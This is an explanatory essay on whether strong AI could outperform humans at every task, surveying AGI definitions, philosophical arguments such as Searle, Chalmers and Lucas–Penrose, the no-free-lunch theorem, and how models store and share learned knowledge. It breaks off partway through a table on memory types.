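# Whether strong AI will outperform humans at every task, and how it could advance mathematics and science

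## What it means to outperform humans at every task

Most people now use "strong AI" to mean an artificial intelligence with general ability at or above the human level. Such a system could turn from chess to tax law to chemistry, as a person can, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Many people expect strong AI to surpass humans at every task, and some expect it to take over much of the work of mathematics and science. They usually reason that a machine keeps everything it learns and can learn without error.

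Some people in the industry think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so nobody can tell whether they were right.

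### The two senses of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean something else. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he defined it as the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things, in contrast to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. He argued against strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since a computer running a program does only what the man does.

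One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no more than before. Defenders of the reply say that a second subsystem in the man now understands Chinese, but Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove.

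The claim that strong AI will outperform humans at every task is about ability, not understanding or self-awareness. Searle's Chinese room argument accepts that a machine could perform well, since the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker. If Searle is right, a machine could outperform every human at every task and still understand nothing. Popular accounts often don't separate ability from having a mind. For example, IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021) describes a system with human-level intelligence and self-awareness that can also solve an unlimited range of problems.

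### General AI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

AGI is the closest term to strong AI when strong AI refers to ability, but its meaning has drifted. According to George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), a small community of researchers kept the idea alive in the 1990s, when thinking machines were an unfashionable subject, and people now commonly treat generality and superhuman ability as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that they are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived years ago.

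Other definitions set a standard that a system can fail to meet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, each weighted at 10%. The tests are adapted from those that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The mathematics tests stop at calculus, far below research level. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring what well-educated individuals can often do, so a system could score 100% and still do worse than specialists in most fields.

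OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, and the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Because the definition covers only "most economically valuable work", a company could meet it and still leave a large minority of jobs to people, along with everything that nobody pays for.

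*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it. The core wording comes from the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

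The same surveys define full automation of labour as the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put this about seventy years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply, a surprising gap given that occupations are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may mistakenly forecast when machines will be adopted rather than when they will be capable. If so, the experts did not agree on what "every task" covers, even with the definition in front of them.

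Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. Nick Bostrom's 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar by comparing the machine with large organisations of people instead of the best individual. Under that definition, a machine that could outdo any single physicist but not a national laboratory would not qualify.

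### Four ways to read "better at every task"

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on which humans a machine has to outperform. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale proposed by Meredith Morris and colleagues, in which a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above all humans. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar place AGI near the top of that scale. Their definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". The choice of definition matters a great deal in research mathematics, because most adults cannot prove any new theorem. A machine that proves one easy new lemma has already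 outperformed the average person, but it may still be far behind the best specialist in a subfield.

Outperforming humans at every task could also mean either that one machine does every task better or that for each task there is some machine that does it better. The second claim is weaker, because a collection of specialist programs could satisfy it, with a Go program for Go and a separate program for each other job. The survey *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) explicitly used this weaker reading when it asked most of its respondents about the time when machines "are collectively able" to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Strong AI implies the stronger claim, that one system has all the abilities at once.

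Only the survey definitions include cost. Suppose a machine proved a theorem with ten million dollars' worth of computation, and a mathematician could have done it in a month. Even if the machine's proof were better, it would not count towards high-level machine intelligence. This obstacle may shrink without any gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend held, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

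Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills because they want to measure cognitive rather than physical ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues count physical ability as a gain in generality but do not require it. Physical ability is still sometimes required, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a system could be dangerous yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Grace and colleagues make no exception for physical tasks, and their list of milestones includes folding laundry and wiring a new house. Whether physical tasks count matters little for mathematics but a great deal for experimental science, where samples have to be handled.

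| Term and source | Better than whom | At how much | One machine or many | Also cheaper | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult (matching is enough) | Ten mental abilities | One | No | Left out |
| AGI, OpenAI | Humans, level unstated | Most economically valuable work | Open | No | Not excluded |
| "Superhuman" AGI, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | All humans | Most tasks | One | No | Not required |
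| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Human workers, level unstated | Every task | Open | Yes | Not excluded |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Human workers, level unstated | Every occupation | Different machines for different jobs will do | Yes | Included |
| Superintelligence, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | The best human brains | Practically every field | One intellect, however built | No | Unstated |
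| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Large organisations of humans | A very broad range of tasks | One system or a collective | No | Left aside |

None of these definitions comes with an agreed list of all tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that phrases such as "any" or "most" cognitive tasks don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what counts as success, so whoever makes the claim can choose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that "human-level" is a formal property, because there is no standard distribution of tasks and people are good mainly at what their surroundings demand. The word "every" removes the need for a rule for combining results, because a single task at which humans stay ahead refutes the claim, but the claim still requires a list of tasks.

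### How demanding "every" is

A small calculation shows how far "every" is from "nearly every". Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of being better than humans at any given task, and consider 1,000 tasks that are independent, so that success or failure at one gives no information about the others. The chance that the system is better at all of them is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If a system has a 99.9% chance of outperforming humans at each of 1,000 tasks, and the results are independent, it will fail at one task on average and is more likely than not to fail at least once. With 10,000 such tasks, its chance of outperforming humans at all of them drops to about 1 in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of outperforming humans at all 1,000 tasks, it would need about a 99.995% chance at each.

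Real tasks draw on shared abilities, so their outcomes are not independent. A system that can prove theorems in algebra can probably prove some in number theory, and a robot with poor control of its fingers will fail at both laundry and wiring. Failures therefore tend to cluster, which raises the chance of winning at every task. If the 1,000 tasks fell into 20 independent groups, and the system had a 99.9% chance of winning everything in a group and otherwise won nothing in it, its chance of winning all 1,000 would be 0.999^20, or about 98%. If all 1,000 tasks were won or lost together, it would be 99.9%.

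Dependence between tasks can also lower the figure. If training for one task makes a system worse at another, success at one makes success at the other less likely, and the chance of succeeding at every task can fall below 37%, even to zero. It is also unrealistic to assume equal odds for every task. The chance of succeeding at all of them can never exceed the chance at the weakest, so a single task with a 10% chance of success limits the overall chance to 10%. Most tests measure average performance, so an excellent result is only weak evidence that a system outperforms humans at every task.

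### Language models, agents and proof assistants

Most of the systems at issue today are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. The training procedure compares the network's prediction for the next word in a passage with the word that comes next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text gives the network a grasp of grammar and, as Musser notes, considerable knowledge of the world, because predicting the next word often requires it.

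The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, hold what it has learned. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation with the model does not change them. The model uses the conversation through its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's question, any attached documents, and the model's own answer so far. Text outside the window does not affect the answer unless a person or program puts it back in.

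After the first round of training, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. The method depends on a trustworthy score, which is easy to produce for a sum with a known answer but much harder to produce for the quality of a research idea.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, can supply this kind of score in mathematics. People or AI systems write proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step.

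An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes a plan and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The result goes into the model's context window, and the model uses it to choose the next step. An agent can work on a problem for much longer than a model that answers once, but an early mistake can affect every later step.

### The two popular reasons

*Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, a Caltech page for the general public, gives reasons why computers might outperform humans: they "have better memories", "don't make mathematical errors", need no sleep, and can gather information quickly from many sources.

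The popular argument goes beyond this in two places. First, it covers every task, while Caltech concludes that machines are superior at "some goals", such as complex calculations and sorting through large amounts of data, and that humans adapt more readily to unfamiliar situations. (Caltech's list of milestones ends in 2020, so its picture of AI as mostly specialised is out of date.) Second, it claims that AI learns without error, which is a much stronger claim than that AI calculates without error and needs its own argument. A calculator that never gets a sum wrong has not learned anything, whereas a language model learns from training text and scored attempts, and either can be wrong.

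## Arguments in principle for and against machines surpassing humans everywhere

The two popular reasons are both about how machines learn. A more general argument starts from what a brain is, and it needs neither perfect memory nor error-free learning:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and people owe their abilities to it and to the rest of the body.
2. Engineers could build a machine that reproduces those abilities.
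3. Nothing shows that evolution took human abilities to the highest level that physics allows.

If these premises are true, machines could match humans, and nobody has good grounds for ruling out machines that do better. This does not establish the popular claim that machines will outperform humans at every task. The conclusion concerns what is possible, without a timeline, and a lack of evidence that humans perform as well as possible does not show that they could be beaten at every task. Humans clearly do perform some tasks as well as possible. For example, an adult who plays noughts and crosses carefully can always force at least a draw, so no machine could beat them.

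### Reproducing what the brain does

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends the first two premises with what he calls the emulation argument. He defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws. Computers can in principle simulate small-scale physical processes to any desired accuracy, so with enough progress they could emulate a brain. Chalmers counts the emulation as AI because it would behave roughly as the person does, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. That measure also lets him set aside Searle's Chinese room.

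In Chalmers's view, the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system at all, which usually means that the mind is partly non-physical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computer program could emulate human thought, but Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be mechanical, and Penrose thought it was a mechanism that relied on quantum processes no algorithm could reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. The argument would still apply to these systems because it covers all machines, not only digital computers.

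The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects that a general-purpose computer can run any computation only if it has unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. He concludes that only something very similar to brain tissue could think very much like a person at a useful speed. He may be right, but a machine can do a person's job without thinking like a person. Kelly himself gives the example of flight, which engineers achieved with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones.

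Many people feel sure that no machine will ever do some particular thing. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed examples, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing "something really new". He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and very short of storage. Optimists who generalise about all machines from a few years of fast progress are also relying on a small sample.

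### How much room there is above the best humans

If humans were already close to the best possible performance, machines could never surpass them by much. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* looks for evidence on this in research on expertise. One of its main examples is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a given date. The contest scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After one year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, although most questions lay outside any expertise they had.

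This is good evidence that most people forecast far below the best human level, but weaker evidence that the best humans are far below the best possible level. A score of 0.07 is already close to perfect, so a machine could not do much better on questions of that kind. Longer-range forecasts leave more room for improvement, because human accuracy on geopolitical events falls towards chance three to five years ahead. Nobody knows how much of that fall a better forecaster could prevent.

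Sotala argues more directly from biology. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, neurons send signals slowly, and the brain already uses a lot of energy. As the number of neurons grows, wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume. These limits are unrelated to the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence had stopped exactly there. People seem able to mentally simulate only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have tens of thousands of variables.

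Among humans, achievement continues to rise with ability even within the top 1%. Sotala cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. In the lowest quarter of the top 1%, 3.8% had earned patents, compared with 7.5% in the highest quarter and 19% in a group selected at one in 10,000. These are correlations, and they cannot show what happens above the human range.

### From human-level machines to much better ones

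In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Because his definition assumes that the machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, his argument covers what would follow from such a machine and gives no reason to believe that one will exist.

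Chalmers starts lower. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

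*Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, a set of philosophy lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, defends the second premise by imagining an emulated brain with far more speed and memory than a biological one. Chalmers himself would not accept that the extra speed is enough, because he does not count faster thinking as more intelligent thinking. The extra memory might help, but Sotala points out that human working memory differs from computer memory, so adding chips to a simulated brain would not simply enlarge it.

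The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) restates the reasoning for the third premise as an induction. If there can be a machine with intelligence of degree n, we can expect one of degree n + 1, and this seems true for any n. The weak point is that the steps may shrink. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is then better than its predecessor, but the total gain, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., never reaches 20. Machines could therefore improve forever and still stay below a ceiling, and the induction doesn't show where that ceiling is.

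### One machine for all tasks

Machines could outperform people at every task without any one machine doing so. Kelly accepts that machines will exceed people in many ways but insists that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares AI with industrial machinery. After two hundred years, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

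The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, thinks AI can close this gap because engineers could, at least in theory, combine many programs in one agent, while people cannot merge their skills in one head. He argues that an agent with all the abilities of the machines of 2020 would, on average, outperform any person across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. A person could still do better than this agent at some tasks. The agent would also have to recognise which program each job needs, and many jobs need several abilities at once. For example, a chemist may change an experiment because of both something they read in a paper and the odd colour of a sample.

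Brain emulation would avoid the problem of combining abilities in one machine, because a working copy of a person would already have all of that person's abilities. But no person is the best in the world at everything, so the copy would still need improvement in nearly every field.

### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a result in mathematical logic shows humans to be more than machines, and Penrose later developed the idea. The argument concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

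1. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such F, a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, F does not prove G, so G is true.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.
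5. The same reasoning works for every F, so no computer program can match her.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove if it is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe that a simple system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent. But F here is a complete and possibly enormous description of her own mathematical reasoning, and mathematicians do not know that their own reasoning is free of hidden contradictions. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it was inconsistent.

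Turing answered a version of Lucas's argument eleven years before Lucas published it. Turing's own theorem shows that any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine does. He also observed that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another may answer it correctly.

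This last reply bears on whether a machine could outperform humans at every task. If engineers add G to F as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves G at once, although it then has an unprovable sentence of its own. So even a successful Lucas–Penrose argument would count only against a single machine that beats humans at all mathematical questions, and each question might still be answerable by some machine. People also have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction, though this does not make them better thinkers than Lucas.

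### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics also cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It is about search, in which a method tries one option after another, never the same one twice, and sees how good each is. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂).

Here f is a problem, meaning a rule that gives every option a value. The number of options tried is m, and d is the list of values found. P is the probability of getting that list, and the sum runs over every possible problem with equal weight. In words, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

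For example, if two boxes may each hold a prize or nothing, there are four possible arrangements. Whichever box a person opens first, it holds a prize in two of the four. Opening it also gives no clue about the other box, which holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Across all possible problems, then, experience gives no advantage on average.

The theorem applies to human search methods too, so it gives humans no special advantage. Its average also gives equal weight to countless problems with no pattern in them. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that the tasks relevant to our universe are nothing like this uniform mixture. A machine could therefore beat humans at every problem anyone will ever meet and lose only on patternless problems that nobody wants solved. The theorem also compares methods by the number of attempts they need, not the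 time they take. A machine that ran a person's exact search method a thousand times faster would need the same number of attempts but finish sooner on every problem.

The theorem rules out a method that needs fewer attempts than humans on every conceivable problem, since any advantage on some problems requires a disadvantage on others. It also means that any method, including human thinking, succeeds because it suits its problems. Chollet's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points. In an experiment, people asked to find the longest route instead did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, going to the farthest point next.

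Kelly concludes more broadly that a do-everything mind cannot perform as well as specialised ones. That is often true when the designs have the same resources, but a general system with more computing power or better training may still beat a specialist, and it only has to beat humans. Yampolskiy overstates the opposite case when he writes that an agent that can choose among many algorithms is exempt from the theorem. The agent's way of choosing is itself a method, and it helps only where there is some clue about which algorithm suits the problem.

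### Whether intelligence is one scale

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on intelligence being comparable between systems. Kelly rejects this assumption and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. If intelligence were a single dimension, he argues, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is poor at most of what humans do well.

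The psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar position in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published it as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed an apparent tension in Pinker's views. He defends the general factor of intelligence, or g, a statistical measure that accounts for much of the variation in people's results across nearly all intelligence tests and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Constantin asked why g, if it measures something real, should stop making sense far above the highest human level.

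Pinker answered that g describes differences among humans within a narrow range. He compared it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems too, but nobody could use the rating to explain how engines work or extrapolate it to a supervehicle. He added that if very high IQ scores were superintelligence, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. This is a good answer to Constantin, because abilities that occur together in people need not occur together in machines. A machine's brilliant result on one test is therefore a poor guide to its results on others.

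Aaronson replied with an argument that does not depend on g, asking us to imagine something that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He argued that the idea is coherent because we would recognise such a thing if we met it. Pinker answered that we would also recognise Superman, but will never meet him. Aaronson then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic being told about a device for doing sums, playing music, reading books and talking to friends. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one invention to do such different things, yet the general-purpose computer does them all. Pinker still thought people underestimate how hard it is to do "everything". He noted that years of heavily funded effort had failed to automate driving, though Aaronson believed the best prototypes were already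 almost as safe as human drivers.

The claim that machines will outperform humans at every task doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, only task-by-task comparisons. Without such a scale, however, one cannot argue that a machine must be better at everything because it is far more intelligent. Most people consider humans far more intelligent than squirrels, yet an unaided human is worse at finding acorns. Humans might likewise outperform a superintelligent machine at a few tasks for which evolution prepared them.

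### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level general AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. The parts of such a system keep changing how they affect one another, and its behaviour depends heavily on context and history, so past data are a poor sample of what it will do next. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough to reproduce their behaviour. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer could have human-level intelligence. Human conversation is one of their main examples.

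Turing addressed a simpler, related objection, that a digital machine could not track the nervous system exactly because the nervous system works with continuous quantities, and a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference later. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, an early calculating machine that also worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for the value of pi, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

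A machine can do a task well without predicting any particular human. Language models, for example, hold long conversations even though nobody has an accurate model of a speaker's brain. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about modelling, their argument weakens the case for brain emulation, which depends on close simulation, but emulation is only one way to build a capable machine.

They are more convincing about tasks that consist of predicting a complex system. Sotala takes an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. There seems to be no way to know, but humans cannot answer the question either. Where some prediction is possible, as with the weather, a machine can be far from perfect and still predict better than any person.

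### Problems that are too costly for any solver

For some problems, the work grows exponentially with size whatever method one uses. For example, computer scientists have proved that, for chess generalized to boards of any size, every method for deciding who can win from a given position needs exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. At one step a second, a person would finish n = 25 in about a year. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would finish n = 60 in about a second but would need around 40,000 years for n = 100. Making the machine a million times faster would raise the n it could handle in a given time by only about 20.

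No machine can solve sufficiently large instances of problems that provably take exponential time, but humans run out of time on much smaller ones. On the largest instances neither can finish, which is enough to refute the strict claim that machines will be better at every task, though it leaves people nothing to do that a machine cannot. Proofs that a problem takes exponential time also usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and many practical problems need only a good answer in an ordinary case.

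Some critics apply similar reasoning to intelligence itself. In Sotala's summary, they argue that the world is so unpredictable that looking further ahead means examining exponentially more possibilities, so extra intelligence soon brings little benefit. He replies that superforecasters were more accurate than other forecasters even when predicting three times as far ahead. At least some of them worked on their forecasts for only a few hours a day, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others did. Looking further ahead may eventually take too much effort, but evidently this does not happen just above the ordinary human level.

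### Tasks that count only if a human does them

Some tasks are defined partly by who does them, so machines could not surpass humans at them however much they improved. A witness in court, for example, reports what she herself saw. A machine might reconstruct the event more accurately from camera footage, but that would be different evidence, and the court would still lack her testimony. Consenting to one's own operation also depends on who does it, as does understanding a proof for oneself, which is a reason many people study mathematics.

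Taken literally, the claim that AI will outperform humans at "every task" is false, because some tasks are defined partly by who does them. No experiment is needed to show this, and it has nothing to do with ability. The Notre Dame notes give the example of the 100 metres at the Olympics. Cars cover the distance faster than any runner, but winning the race is still an achievement because the contest is between people. To make the claim worth testing, one can define tasks by their results, such as a correct verdict or a valid proof, and leave out those that mention who does them. Grace and colleagues made a similar exclusion in their survey.

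It is not always clear which tasks only a human can do. Pinker asked whether "everything" includes human goals such as achieving notoriety or vindicating one's pet ideas. A machine could pursue these goals on someone's behalf but could not have them in that person's place. A machine could also do some jobs, such as comforting a patient, that some people would rather leave to a human. That preference can change, unlike the fact that only a witness can give their own testimony.

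## The argument from retained memory

When Caltech lists better memory among the advantages of computers, few people would disagree, since a cheap hard disk can hold a library word for word. But a hard disk full of medical textbooks cannot treat a patient. To support the claim about every task, the argument from memory has to cover skills as well as records. Its strongest form goes like this:

1. Whatever a digital machine has learned is a set of numbers, and people can store numbers exactly.
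2. They can also copy the numbers to other machines. What one machine learns, all its copies can have, and the knowledge outlasts any particular piece of hardware.
3. Human knowledge does not transfer this way. Each person starts from almost nothing, forgets much of what they learn and dies with most of the rest.
4. Machine knowledge can therefore keep accumulating until it exceeds what any person could learn in a lifetime.

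The first two steps are true of today's language models, and the third is roughly true of people, although books and teaching help. The fourth step is the problem, because keeping a finished set of numbers is easy, but adding to it without damaging what is already there remains unsolved.

### Storing and copying what a machine has learned

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, several of which concern memory. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time, and on one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits (125 megabytes) in total. Bostrom adds that people may never fill even that, because they take in information so slowly. A program can run in as many exact copies as the hardware allows. A billion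 copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each would have whatever the others had learned in that hour.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, contrasts copying a digital mind with raising a human. A person typically needs two or three decades before doing productive work, whereas a copy of a digital mind is productive at once and costs only the hardware to run it. Digital minds could also package a skill as a module, so that others could install it once one mind had mastered it.

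Bostrom says that minds can swap memories directly only if they represent them in the same format, which would rule out the first generation of brain emulations. Sotala says that sharing skills depends on how far skills can be separated into modules, and on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. Current language models meet these conditions poorly. The same weights serve many skills, so an engineer cannot simply extract organic chemistry from one model and add it to another. The nearest thing to a skill module is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Any copy of the original model can use the adapter, but a model with different weights generally cannot.

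Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the methods behind modern neural networks, explains the advantage by comparing two kinds of computer in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different hardware, which makes the model immortal, but they use a lot of energy and must be manufactured precisely. In "mortal" computation, a low-power analogue device learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the original device died. Brains are like this, since one person's connection strengths would make no sense in another person's head.

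A model is immortal in this sense as long as somebody keeps its file and a machine that can run it. This holds whatever the file contains, so a model that has stopped learning is as immortal as one that still learns.

### How copies share what they learn

Copies of a neural network can learn from different data and pool the results. Suppose K copies start with the same weights, w. Each reads a different batch of text and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number for every weight, showing how a small change to that weight would affect the errors on that batch. The copies then exchange gradients, and all of them make the same update:

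w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_K) / K

Here g₁ is the first copy's gradient, g₂ is the second's, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Every copy makes the same change, so the copies remain identical. If the batches are of equal size, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all K batches before updating its weights. Together, the copies process K batches in roughly the time one copy takes to process a single batch.

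CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes an interview in which Hinton said that copies of a neural network with a trillion connections would share on the order of a trillion bits at a time. He has given different figures in other talks. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, he compared about 100 bits in a spoken sentence with a billion bits shared between digital agents, a ratio of ten million. With a trillion bits, the ratio would be ten billion. At one sentence every three seconds, a person would have to listen day and night for about 950 years to receive a trillion bits. Hinton considers this faster sharing one reason why large chatbots hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

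The comparison shows that digital copies have a far faster connection, but it exaggerates how much they learn through it. Most of the bits in a gradient specify adjustments to a trillion weights rather than new facts, and many of those adjustments are tiny or cancel out over later updates. Counting a sentence as 100 bits also understates how much it can convey to a listener who already knows a lot. For example, telling a chemist that a reaction needs a dry flask may save her a month of work.

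Averaging also weakens anything that only one copy saw. If one copy in 10,000 reads about an obscure chemist and the other batches are unrelated to her, the shared update moves the weights towards that fact only a ten-thousandth as far as the copy would have moved alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a recent classification that lists gradient dilution among the ways models lose rare knowledge.

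The copies must also stay synchronized. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, so averaging their weights usually produces a network that works badly. The sharing that Hinton describes happens during training. When millions of people talk to copies of a chatbot, those copies do not normally compute or exchange gradients.

### The three memories of present systems

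A system built on a language model can keep information in its weights, in its context window, or in external files that it can search. These three kinds of memory have very different strengths.

| Memory | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge and skills from training | Most details of the training text, and some older learning if training continues | Training, and hardware to hold the weights |
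| Context window | The exact text of the current task | Anything outside the window | Computation, which rises with the length of the text |
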